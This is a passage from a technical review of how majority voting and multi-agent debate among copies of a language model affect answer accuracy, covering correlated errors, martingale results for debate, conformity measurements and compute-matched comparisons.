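Choi and colleagues also prove that if each of N copies is right with probability p above 1/2, the vote is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2N(p − 1/2)²). For five copies, each right 60% of the time, this bound is only 9.5%, while the exact probability is 68.3%. The theorems show that accuracy approaches 100% as N grows when the right answer is the most likely one, but for small groups the exact calculation is much more informative.

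### The ceiling

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. With unlimited samples and no ties, the vote therefore always returns the model's most likely answer. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) formally states that accuracy on a single question is then 1 if the most likely answer is right and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on a whole test is then the share of questions on which the most likely answer is right.

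This ceiling can be higher or lower than the accuracy of a single draw, or equal to it. One of Liu's examples is a set of two-answer questions in which each draw is right 80% of the time on three-fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Liu's formula gives these accuracies:

| Votes | Questions at 80% | Questions at 30% | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
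| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 63.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 62.8% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 2.6% | 61.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Voting helps at first because accuracy on the easier questions rises quickly. It soon levels off, while accuracy on the harder questions continues to fall. Liu cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on physics questions rose and then fell as the number of votes increased.

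In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) estimated the ceiling for real models from at least 80 answers per problem. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the open model GPT-OSS-20B had a ceiling of 90.0%, and a vote among five samples reached 85.4%. They also found that a program can use fewer samples by stopping once the answers agree strongly enough. With this rule, an average of three samples per problem did as well as a fixed ten on another set of maths problems, and an average of about ten did as well as a fixed hundred.

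A mixture of models can have a higher ceiling than any of its members. Combining GPT-OSS-20B with a weaker model, whose own ceiling was 73.0%, raised the ceiling to 93.3%. That figure depends on the proportion of samples taken from each model. When Komiyama and colleagues chose the proportions using the previous year's competition, mixtures of three models equalled or beat their best member in 64% of cases.

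### Random and systematic errors

A *random error* is a wrong answer that changes from one sample to the next, such as an arithmetic slip. A *systematic error* is a wrong answer that the model gives in most or all samples, perhaps because it learned something false or because the question makes a particular mistake likely. Voting removes random errors as long as the right answer is the most common one, but it doesn't remove systematic errors, however many samples are taken.

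Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, express the difference in a formula. Let p be the chance that a draw is right and κ the fraction of wrong draws that give the most popular wrong answer. The right answer's lead over that wrong answer is

p − κ(1 − p).

If a model answers correctly with probability p = 0.4 and three wrong answers are equally likely, each wrong answer has probability 0.2. Then κ is 1/3, and the correct answer's lead over the most common wrong answer is 0.2. If all the wrong draws give the same answer, that answer has probability 0.6, so κ is 1 and the lead is −0.2. Drawing more samples from the same model under the same conditions gives a more precise estimate of the lead but cannot change its sign.

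Shen and Yao measured κ on multiple-choice questions for which a vote among 20 samples had failed. On many of these questions, every wrong sample gave the same answer. Wrong answers were more concentrated in larger models and in those trained for reasoning. The baseline, which assumes that wrong answers are chosen uniformly, is too lenient, because a failed vote already implies that some wrong answer was popular. But choosing questions on which the vote failed does not explain why every wrong sample so often gave the same answer.

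When a vote picks the wrong answer, the right one may still be among the samples. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models each answered 150 questions 16 times. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was right in 87.7%. So 43% of the failed votes had a correct answer among the samples, and no method of choosing among the 16 could have fixed the other 57%.

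A model may produce a correct sample and still be bad at recognising it. Shen and Yao asked Qwen3-8B to choose between an answer it had reached partway through its reasoning and its final answer, without telling it which was which. When only the earlier answer was right, the model picked it 6.7% of the time on one test and never on another.

### Independent draws with shared mistakes

Draws on any one question are independent once q is known, so seeing one doesn't help predict the next. Across a whole test, however, their errors are correlated. If one draw is wrong, the question is probably hard for this model, so a second draw is more likely to be wrong too.

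In Liu's example, 40% of draws are wrong, but when the first draw on a question is wrong, the second is wrong 55% of the time. The correlation between two draws on the same question is the variance of q across questions divided by m(1 − m), where m is the average accuracy. Here that is 0.06/0.24, or 0.25. If q were the same for every question, the correlation would be zero.

This is why the five-vote calculation can't use average accuracy alone. An average of 60% would predict 68.3% accuracy with five votes, but Liu's set reaches only 63.0%. Choi and colleagues' five-vote results show how much this matters in practice.

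| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, one answer | Qwen2.5-7B, five votes | Llama 3.1-8B, one answer | Llama 3.1-8B, five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 73.2% | 89.0% |
| Grade-school maths | 87.1% | 94.0% | 73.9% | 87.3% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 74.4% | 82.0% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 54.0% | 37.9% | 51.6% |
| Sentence completion | 78.8% | 80.3% | 62.7% | 69.3% |
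| Common sense | 81.5% | 83.0% | 67.7% | 78.0% |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 47.7% | 48.7% | 44.4% | 49.7% |

If Qwen had a 78.7% chance of answering each medical question correctly, a vote among five answers would score at least 93%. The actual score was 79.4%, so most of its mistakes on these questions seem to be systematic. In arithmetic, where the average was only slightly higher, voting removed nearly all the errors. A slip in a calculation can produce many different wrong numbers, which rarely match, whereas a false belief about a drug tends to produce the same wrong option each time. Llama gained more than Qwen on every test except arithmetic, so it probably made more random errors. Qwen's gains of one or two points on tests of about 300 questions are too small to mean much.

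Sampling a model more times does not remove the mistakes its samples share. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) tested whether an additional verdict from the same model could improve the decisions of a panel of samples. An additional verdict can change the decision only when the panel is almost evenly divided. The paper tried five ways of producing it, including majority votes among fresh samples and changes to the prompt, and none gave a statistically reliable gain in those close cases.

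### How much samples from one model differ

Most recent measurements concern open-ended writing. Researchers typically use an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then compare the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which covers 23 models and 13 languages, reports an average similarity of 0.857 between one model's responses to the same prompt, 0.750 between responses from different models, and 0.657 between responses from people.

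The comparison with people sets repeated samples from one model against responses from about three different people, because nobody can ask a person the same question many times and get fresh answers. Comparing different models with different people is fairer. The gap in similarity is then less than half as large, and in Basque it reverses, with people's responses more alike than the models'.

An earlier study, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), found heavy repetition within single models at temperature 1. It also tested 42 models on five versions of each of 30 prompts, and responses remained fairly similar when the prompts were reworded. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the earlier study had no human baseline and that a similarity score means little unless we know what score to expect by chance. The multilingual study includes a human baseline and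 still finds that samples from one model are more alike than people's responses in all 13 languages.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used 25 measures of content and form and found that whole-response embeddings capture only part of the content and almost none of the form. Repetition within a model has increased on most of these measures.

Only differences between final answers matter for voting. Text similarity is a poor guide to these, because nearly identical solutions can differ in the last digit and the same mistake can appear in quite different wording. Shen and Yao's measurements of wrong answers are therefore more relevant than any of the similarity scores.

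### What temperature changes

If the whole answer is one word, temperature changes how often each answer appears but not their order. In the earlier four-answer question, the right answer has a 40% chance at T = 1 and the others have 20% each. The right answer rises to 57% at T = 0.5 and falls to 32% at T = 2. It is the most likely answer at every temperature, so the ceiling stays the same, but the vote needs more samples to reach it at higher temperatures.

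When the model reasons first, temperature can change which answer is most likely. In the earlier example with methods A, B and C, suppose the choice of method depends on a single word. The answer 15 has a probability of 60% at T = 1, 53% at T = 0.5 and 39% at T = 0.25. Below about T = 0.42, 12 becomes the more likely answer, and a vote over unlimited samples would return it. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the single most likely line of reasoning and away from an answer that several less likely lines lead to.

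The example would work the other way if 12 were correct. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* argues more generally that extra diversity always helps if someone can recognise a right answer among the samples, but can harm a vote by pushing the right answer down the ranking. Changing the temperature can therefore change the sign of the lead in Shen and Yao's formula without changing the model, though not necessarily for the better.

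### Errors shared by different models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Combining different models therefore helps less with systematic errors than it would if each model had its own. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), an average of 87% of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Correlated errors only partly explain the vote's lower score, since a vote that includes weaker models can score below the strongest model even without them.

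Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. Under a standard formula, n judges whose errors have correlation ρ provide as much statistical information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For ten judges, this is about 3.5, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. Adding more judges at the same correlation can never raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 4.8.

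The correlation can be much higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. In other research, the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the models' correlation probably reflects events that no forecaster could have foreseen, but switching to a different model still doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

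### Averaging two guesses from one person

People can also make better estimates by guessing more than once. In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each answer, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone.

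In *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues recalculated these results from the raw data and repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance. The figures below are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Experiment | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, immediate | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| 2008, after three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
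| 2014, immediate | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| 2014, after three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

Vul and Pashler found a larger benefit after a delay between guesses, as they expected, because the second guess would depend less on the first. Steegen and colleagues found almost the same improvement over the first guess with and without the delay (50 and 48). However, the delay did increase the improvement over the second guess, so the evidence on waiting is mixed.

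Suppose each of a person's guesses also has the same systematic error b, plus independent random error with variance σ². The mean squared error is then b² + σ² for one guess and b² + σ²/n for the average of n guesses. In the 2008 study's immediate condition, the mean squared error was about 597 for single guesses and 508 for the average of two, which gives a σ² of about 177 and a b² of about 420. On these assumptions, even the average of a very large number of guesses would still have about three-quarters of the first guess's mean squared error.

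The comparison with copies of a model is loose. An average can be closer to the truth than any of the guesses, for instance when one is too high and another too low, but a vote can only return an answer that some copy gave. Two votes are no better than one, since they either agree or tie. The participants also knew they had already answered and had to give a different number the second time, whereas copies that vote don't see each other's answers and can repeat them.

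Expertise can remove the benefit of averaging one person's repeated estimates. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, asked people to estimate how many asterisks they had been shown, which was between 50 and 100. Averaging each person's estimates improved accuracy in the first experiment. In the second, 12 practice trials with feedback made people much more accurate, but also so consistent that averaging their own estimates no longer helped, though averaging across different people still did. Something similar probably happens with a model whose samples nearly always agree, because a vote can only correct errors that vary between samples.

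## What changes when copies read each other's answers

In a debate for accuracy, copies read one another's answers and revise their own before voting, so the value of the exchange is how much more accurate the vote is after it than before. Under the assumptions of a mathematical model by Choi and colleagues, reading other answers moves a copy's belief up or down but doesn't change its chance of being right on average.

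### Beliefs as counts

In the model, a copy's belief about a question is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer, which work like votes already counted. To answer, the copy draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over such sets, with the counts as its parameters, and then draws an answer using those probabilities. Over both steps, the chance of each answer is its share of the total count. A copy with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one is right with probability 3/5, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6.

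After reading a round of answers, including its own last answer, the copy adds 1 to an answer's count each time that answer appears. If five copies all have counts (3,2) and every copy reads every answer, one round can end in six ways.

| Right answers among the five | Probability | New counts | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | (8,2) | 0.8 |
| 4 | 25.9% | (7,3) | 0.7 |
| 3 | 34.6% | (6,4) | 0.6 |
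| 2 | 23.0% | (5,5) | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7.7% | (4,6) | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1.0% | (3,7) | 0.3 |

A split of 4 to 1 in favour of the right answer raises the belief from 0.6 to 0.7, and a split of 2 to 3 lowers it to 0.5. The probability-weighted average across all possible splits is still 0.6, because five copies with a belief of 0.6 give three right answers on average, and (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 0.6.

The belief in a single debate can still move far from 0.6. Its standard deviation across debates is about 0.11 after one round. Later rounds change the belief less, because each adds five votes to a growing total, and with unlimited rounds the standard deviation levels off at about 0.17. Each debate eventually settles on a belief that depends heavily on chance in the early draws.

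### The martingale theorem

A *martingale* is a random process whose expected next value, given its history, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example. Choi and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that a copy's belief in the right answer is a martingale if, in every round, that belief equals the average belief of the copy itself and the copies whose answers it reads.

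The proof is the calculation above with letters in place of numbers. Let p be the copy's belief, A the total of its counts and n the number of answers it reads. The condition implies that, on average, np of those answers are right, so the expected new belief is (Ap + np)/(A + n), which equals p.

The condition holds when identical copies all read one another. It can fail when each copy reads only its neighbours, as in a ring of four. If a copy has by chance seen more wrong answers than its neighbours, its belief in the right answer tends to rise in the next round, or to fall if it has seen fewer. But if all copies start with the same counts, these changes cancel out over many debates, and the average belief stays at its starting value regardless of which copies read which.

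Theorem 2 is about one copy's chance of being right. It does not show that debate cannot beat a majority vote in expectation, although *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says Choi and colleagues proved this. In the model, with a belief of 0.6, a vote among five copies is right 68.3% of the time before they read each other's answers. After one round, the chance that a new vote is right depends on which row of the table occurred, and the average over the rows is 66.7%. Debate has made the vote slightly worse even though no copy has become less accurate on average.

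This happens because all five copies have updated on the same five draws. They now tend to be right or wrong together, so voting improves accuracy less. On a question where the starting belief is only 0.4, the same effect helps, and the vote's accuracy rises from 31.7% to 33.3%. In this model, debate moves the vote's accuracy closer to that of a single copy.

### An answer counts and its argument doesn't

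The theorem's most important assumption is that each copy counts another copy's answer as one vote and ignores the reasoning behind it, so it cannot recognise a good solution when it reads one. The update does not depend on which answer is correct, so the theorem applies equally well to belief in the wrong answer.

The counting model is a poor description of the factoring problem discussed earlier, where a copy can check a proposed factor with one division. If one copy answered 83 and four others gave wrong factors, the model would give 83 one vote and the wrong answers four. The theorem therefore applies when copies count answers instead of checking them. Whether real models do this is an empirical question.

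### Five copies on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and, separately, among five copies of Llama 3.1-8B, at temperature 1, on the seven tests whose voting results appear in the previous section. They tried three designs. In the first, every copy reads all the others' answers. In the sparse design, each copy reads only some of them. In the centralised design, one copy combines the others' answers and writes the update. The figures are averages over the seven tests.

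| Procedure | Rounds | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | – | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote without debate | – | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Every copy reads every other | 2 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Every copy reads every other | 3 | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Every copy reads every other | 5 | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse | 2 | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Sparse | 3 | 72.2% | 67.9% |
| Sparse | 5 | 71.6% | 67.5% |
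| Centralised | 2 | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Centralised | 3 | 66.1% | 60.5% |
| Centralised | 5 | 66.7% | 56.7% |

The vote beat all nine debate settings for both models. Six of the nine settings for Qwen and three of the nine for Llama fell below the single-copy average, although Choi and colleagues write that debate consistently outperforms a single copy. More rounds of debate usually worsened the results.

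The gap between debate and voting varied widely by subject. Qwen's best debate setting trailed the vote by 3.1 points on average, entirely because of the hundred arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. Over the other six tests, debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. Qwen did better in debate than by voting on professional medicine (80.5% against 79.4%) and common sense (85.7% against 83.0%), though with about 300 questions per test these leads could be noise. With arithmetic excluded, Llama's best debate setting still trailed the vote by more than 2 points.

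To test the martingale prediction, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual copies over five rounds and found it roughly constant. Qwen's accuracy went from 82.3% to 83.4% on common-sense questions, although it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. They also took copies partway through a sparse debate on formal logic and ran the next round five times from the same point. The new average was within about 2.5 points of the old one in all six comparisons, as the theorem predicts.

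The tracking seems to start after most of the change had occurred. Single copies of Qwen scored 81.4% on the arithmetic test, but the debating copies were right on 54.0% of the questions in round 1 and 49.4% in round 5. Round 1 is almost certainly the first revision, since five independent copies that were each right 54% of the time could hardly reach 99% by voting. If so, reading other answers for the first time lowered the copies' accuracy by 27 points. On grade-school maths, the equivalent fall was from 87.1% to 77.4%. Neither a martingale nor a copy that merely counted votes would behave this way.

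Some of the loss may come from length limits and scoring rather than persuasion. Choi and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens, so a copy that discusses five solutions might run out of room, or it might state its answer in a form the scoring program misses. When they used the answer-extraction method of Du and colleagues on grade-school maths, a single copy scored 66.2%, a vote 67.0% and debate 75.3%. When they required every copy to end with its answer in a fixed format, the scores were 87.1%, 94.0% and 88.7%. Changing how answers were extracted therefore reversed the ranking of voting and debate, and some of the early enthusiasm for debate may have come from this scoring effect.

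Choi and colleagues also tried to bias the exchange towards correct answers. In one version, a copy that gave a correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's five-round average from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above the score from voting. Nobody can use this rule in practice because it requires knowing the answer. It also makes debate look more effective than it is, since even a copy that guesses afresh in every round will often end up right if it stops at a correct answer. Two usable versions relied on the majority answer instead. In one, a copy kept its answer if it matched the last majority, and in the other, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised the two-round average to about 76.3%, just short of the 76.9% that the copies would have scored by voting at the start.

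### One strong solution against four weak ones

Hu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from a model in which the content of a response does matter. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, restate their theorems next to those of Choi and colleagues. In the model of Hu and colleagues, an unobserved concept lies behind each response, for instance a correct or an incorrect reading of the problem. Given the concept, a response depends on nothing else. A copy that reads n responses z₁, …, zₙ to a question x then weighs each concept θ by

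P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ).

Suppose a correct and an incorrect reading are equally plausible at first. Four copies each give a wrong solution that is twice as likely under the incorrect reading, and a fifth gives a right solution that is 50 times as likely under the correct one, perhaps because every step checks out. The odds in favour of the correct reading are then 50 to 2⁴, or 50 to 16, which is a probability of 76%. In the counting model, the same 4-to-1 split would push every copy towards the wrong answer.

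The main condition, which Hu and colleagues call a correct seed, is that at least one copy's first response fits the true concept better than any other concept. They prove that expected accuracy is higher after a round containing such a response than after a round without one. If some further regularity conditions also hold, the final result of the debate is more likely to be right than the initial vote.

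The first of these theorems only compares debates with and without a good response, so a debate with a good response could still end up less accurate than it began. The theoretical model also treats each response as separate evidence, which is wrong for copies that share a misconception. If the wrong solution in the example were three times as likely under the incorrect reading as under the correct one, four repetitions would multiply the odds of the incorrect reading by 81, and the probability of the correct reading would fall to 38%. But a reader learns almost nothing new from the third and fourth repetitions of a systematic error.

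Yoa and colleagues consider the two theories compatible. Debate neither helps nor hurts on average when copies treat all answers alike, but it can correct errors when one response carries much stronger evidence than the rest. I think the theories disagree about whether a copy can tell a good solution from a bad one, since Hu and colleagues assume that it can and Choi and colleagues assume that it can't.

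To use this, Yoa and colleagues let one copy, the leader, answer first and consult others only if the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest that it is unsure. They report accuracy similar to a full debate, using about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single answer. Their proof that consulting helps assumes the very points in dispute: that reading a right answer makes the leader more accurate by some fixed amount, and that reading only wrong ones does no harm.

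### Confidence scores and more varied starting answers

Zhu and colleagues keep the counting model but change two of its parts. The first is the set of starting answers. They sample a larger pool and choose five that include as many different answers as possible, instead of sampling only five and debating those. This makes the right answer more likely to be present at the start.

Their proof that this raises the chance of success assumes that debates with more distinct starting answers are at least as likely to succeed. That assumption is doubtful in a model where copies count votes. Suppose a pool of ten samples contains six right answers and four different wrong ones. Five samples picked at random would include three right answers on average. The five most varied samples would include only one right answer, so every copy would read four votes for wrong answers. Variety harms copies that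 can only count votes, although it helps if they can recognise the right answer among several.

The second change, which does break the martingale, has each copy state its confidence in its answer on a scale from 0 to 10 and gives more weight to more confident answers. In the earlier example of five copies with counts (3,2), if each right answer adds 0.8 to its count and each wrong one adds 0.4, a split of 3 right answers to 2 wrong moves the belief from 0.6 to 5.4/8.2, or about 0.66. Averaged over all possible splits, the new belief is about 0.65. This upward drift would disappear if confidence were unrelated to correctness.

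Untrained models are bad at rating their own confidence. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, asked copies of three small models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 before any exchange. Between 78.5% and 95.6% of the ratings were exactly 100, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was at most 0.17. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained their copies by reinforcement learning. The reward includes a term proportional to log w for a right answer and log(1 − w) for a wrong one, where w is the stated confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1. This term penalizes overconfidence. Another term rewards right answers, to teach the copies to use each other's ratings.

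They report that their methods consistently beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six question-answering benchmarks. But the training uses known correct answers, so it adds information that the original copies did not have. Isolating the effect of the exchange requires comparing these methods with a vote among copies with the same training.

### Why a copy changes its answer

A copy may change its answer because it has read a better argument, because most other copies disagree with it, or because it is answering again with new random draws. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), as described by Bertalanič and Fortuna, found that debate can lower accuracy over time as models abandon right answers under pressure from others, even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. Counting changed answers does not show why they changed, because some would have changed without the debate.

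Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with two controls. In each condition, ten copies of a model answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each copy saw the answers, confidence ratings and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction condition, each copy got the same kind of revision prompt but saw only its own previous answer. In the third condition, each copy saw reasoning about unrelated problems. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school maths problems with larger and odder ones, and from difficult subjects in MMLU, such as college physics and accounting. The table gives the accuracy of the average copy and of the ten-copy vote after the last round.

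| Test and model | Debate: copy | Debate: vote | Self-correction: copy | Self-correction: vote | Unrelated: copy | Unrelated: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1% | 58.8% | 54.0% | 61.0% | 55.1% | 63.2% |
| Maths, Llama 3.1-8B | 36.9% | 39.3% | 32.2% | 41.0% | 26.2% | 40.3% |
| Maths, Ministral-3-8B | 14.4% | 20.7% | 37.3% | 48.3% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9% | 60.7% | 62.2% | 66.7% | 61.7% | 65.0% |
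| MMLU, Llama 3.1-8B | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.4% | 47.7% | 39.8% | 43.7% |
| MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 59.0% | 62.0% | 63.5% | 65.3% | 61.8% | 65.3% |

The vote after self-correction was more accurate than the vote after debate in all six rows. But in three of them (Llama on both tests and Qwen on maths), the average copy was more accurate after debate. For Llama on maths, reading the others' work raised the average copy's score by 4.7 points more than self-correction did, but the vote was 1.7 points lower. Voting added 8.8 points after self-correction and only 2.4 after debate. The counting model predicts this effect because copies that have read the same answers make the same mistakes, which leaves less for a vote to correct.

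The sizes of these differences are uncertain. Only Qwen on maths was tested on a large sample (1,017 problems). The other rows use 100 questions, each run three times, and neither of Llama's differences was statistically significant. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, Qwen scored 61.7% on MMLU with debate and 60.0% with self-correction, so the 6-point advantage of working alone disappeared.

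Ministral on maths is the only clear case of debate doing serious harm. Copies with a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time in the final round. Bertalanič and Fortuna looked at the 100 cases in which self-correction succeeded and debate failed, and in 56 of them a majority of the debating copies had been right before they read each other's answers.

#### Conformity or a new draw

Bertalanič and Fortuna measure conformity by how often a copy adopts its peers' most common answer, which was as high as 85.5% for Qwen on MMLU. This figure seems to include copies that held the common answer all along, and 87.2% of Qwen's copies already agreed on the most common answer in the first round, before reading anything from the others. With unrelated reasoning, the rate was about 25%, as expected by chance on these four-option questions.

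Agreement after the last round is better evidence, because it can be compared with agreement after self-correction, where copies don't see their peers' answers. Agreement was 90.1% after debate and 81.7% after self-correction for Qwen on MMLU, and 67.6% and 46.5% for Llama on maths. Reading peers' answers clearly increases agreement between copies. These figures alone don't show whether the copies conformed or were persuaded, since a good argument would also produce agreement. The accuracy figures suggest that persuasion was not the main cause, except perhaps for Llama.

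Copies seem to lose many right answers in a debate because they sample a new answer when they revise. In the maths debates, Qwen's copies gave up 6.9% of their right answers. They gave up 6.2% when they revised alone and 7.1% after reading about unrelated problems, so nearly all of the loss in the debates would probably have happened without the other copies.

#### Gains and losses

Bertalanič and Fortuna call an exchange constructive if copies correct a larger percentage of their wrong answers than they lose of their right ones. An exchange can meet this definition without raising accuracy, because the two percentages have different bases. On MMLU, Qwen's copies corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and lost 12.9% of their right ones. But about 60% of their answers were right before the exchange, so for every 100 answers they would gain 7.6 right ones and lose 7.7, leaving average accuracy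 almost unchanged.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives the general rule. If a wrong copy becomes right with probability g in each round and a right copy becomes wrong with probability l, accuracy moves towards

p* = g/(g + l).

Copies that start below p* improve, and copies that start above it get worse. For Qwen on MMLU, p* is 0.189/(0.189 + 0.129), or 59%, close to the 59.9% that its copies had reached. For Ministral on maths, where g is 10.7% and l is 70.0%, p* is 13%, and its copies were at 14.4%.

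The formula also shows the effect of new draws alone. If a copy answers again with probability r, and each new answer is right with probability q, then g = rq and l = r(1 − q), so p* = q. Many answers may change, but average accuracy ends at the level independent sampling would give. For debate to do better, copies have to switch from wrong to right more often than they would by chance. The formula assumes that g and l stay the same however many peers are right, which is surely not exactly true, so it is best used as a check on averages.

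### More agents, more samples or more thinking

When a debate beats a single answer, the gain may come from the exchange, the additional samples or longer reasoning. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates these sources by what each call to the model can read. Independent calls followed by a vote count as more samples, and one copy continuing from its own earlier output counts as more thinking. A system counts as having more agents only if some call reads what another copy wrote.

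In Choi and colleagues' results, averaged over both models and all seven tests, one copy scored 67.0%, a vote among five scored 74.7%, and two rounds of debate in which every copy read all the others' answers scored 71.5%. The extra samples therefore added nearly 8 points, and the exchange took away about 3. Comparing debate only with the single copy would show just the net gain of 4.5 points.

Debate had the larger compute budget in that comparison, because the vote used only the five copies' first answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule is that a method using less compute rules out a gain from communication if it does at least as well as debate, but evidence for a gain requires comparing debate with a method that had at least as much compute.

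More thinking helped Qwen a great deal in Bertalanič and Fortuna's study. A single copy scored 25.6% on the maths problems when the prompt asked for a very short solution, and 43.5% when a longer prompt gave it room to work and told it to check its answer. On MMLU, one copy with the longer prompt scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, while the ten-copy debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. Tran and Kiela's equal-budget test, described earlier, points the same way for budgets of 500 thinking tokens or more. However, Bertalanič and Fortuna's longer prompt also differed in wording, and it lowered Ministral's maths score from 24.7% to 18.7%.

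Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a three-round debate among five copies of Llama 3.1-8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The debate scored 56.7% and used about as many tokens as 22 independent samples. A vote among only 16 samples scored 58.1%. The 95% interval for the difference (debate minus vote) runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points, which rules out a large benefit from debate but not a small one.

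Another condition replaced every message from a peer with an answer to a different question. Accuracy was 55.0%, only 1.7 points lower than in the real debate. If the copies had learned much from one another's arguments, accuracy should have fallen further without them. The real messages did affect agreement. All five copies ended the debate agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples, which matters to anyone who treats unanimity as a sign that an answer is reliable.

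Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then re-examined nine published studies of multi-agent systems, many of which are not debates between copies. In 123 comparisons, the system had beaten a single greedy answer and the study also reported a baseline with several samples. The system's advantage disappeared against that baseline in 53 of them. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this proportion is weak evidence about the literature as a whole.

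### Larger and newer models

Most of these measurements come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released well before the current frontier models. Bertalanič and Fortuna leave open whether frontier models, or models trained to reason at length, behave the same way. They might not, because a model that is better at checking a solution should keep more of its own right answers and adopt more of its peers' right answers, which would raise p*. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead in debate on MuSiQue, described earlier, fits this explanation, although unused tokens may account for part of the lead.

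Choi and colleagues tested two larger models. With three copies of GPT-4, voting and the best debate setting scored within about a point of each other on all four tests. With five copies of Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on grade-school maths, which left debate little room to improve, and the best debate setting scored 94.0%. The two tied on sentence completion.

In a preliminary test, Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated their maths experiment with the same 32-billion-parameter model. One copy scored 51.5%, debate 58.6%, and self-correction, in which each copy revised its answer alone, 63.0%. No copy abandoned a right answer in the last round of debate, so pressure to abandon good solutions can't explain why debate did worse than self-correction. After debate, 96.5% of the copies agreed on the most common answer, and at least one copy was right on only 59.9% of the problems, compared with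 70.0% after self-correction. The larger model's copies seem to have settled on an answer too early and stopped looking for others.

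## Giving the copies different prompts, roles or evidence

Copies with the same prompt tend to share mistakes, and reading each other's answers makes them even more alike. Many designers therefore make the copies differ, usually by giving each one a role. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers mostly assign these roles by hand and rarely test whether the roles themselves improve the debate.

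### What each difference changes

| Difference | Example | New facts about the question? | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same question in other words | No | Which slips occur, and sometimes how a copy reads the question |
| Persona or expertise | "You are a rigorous mathematician" | No | Method and style |
| Instruction to agree or disagree | "Look for errors before accepting an answer" | No | How readily a copy changes its answer |
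| Assigned answer | "Argue that the factor is 83" | No, if whoever assigns it doesn't know the truth | Which arguments a copy writes |
| Evidence | A document that only one copy sees | Yes | What one copy can tell another |

The earlier derivation counted every copy's prompt as part of the input X, so someone who has all of X and the weights W learns nothing about the right answer Y from the transcript in any of these cases. But when the prompts differ, no copy has all of X. Copy A has only its own part, X_A, so the information it can gain about Y from copy B's message M is I(Y;M | X_A,W). This is zero if B differs only in its persona, because the choice of persona is unrelated to the right answer, but it can be well above zero if B has a relevant document that A lacks.

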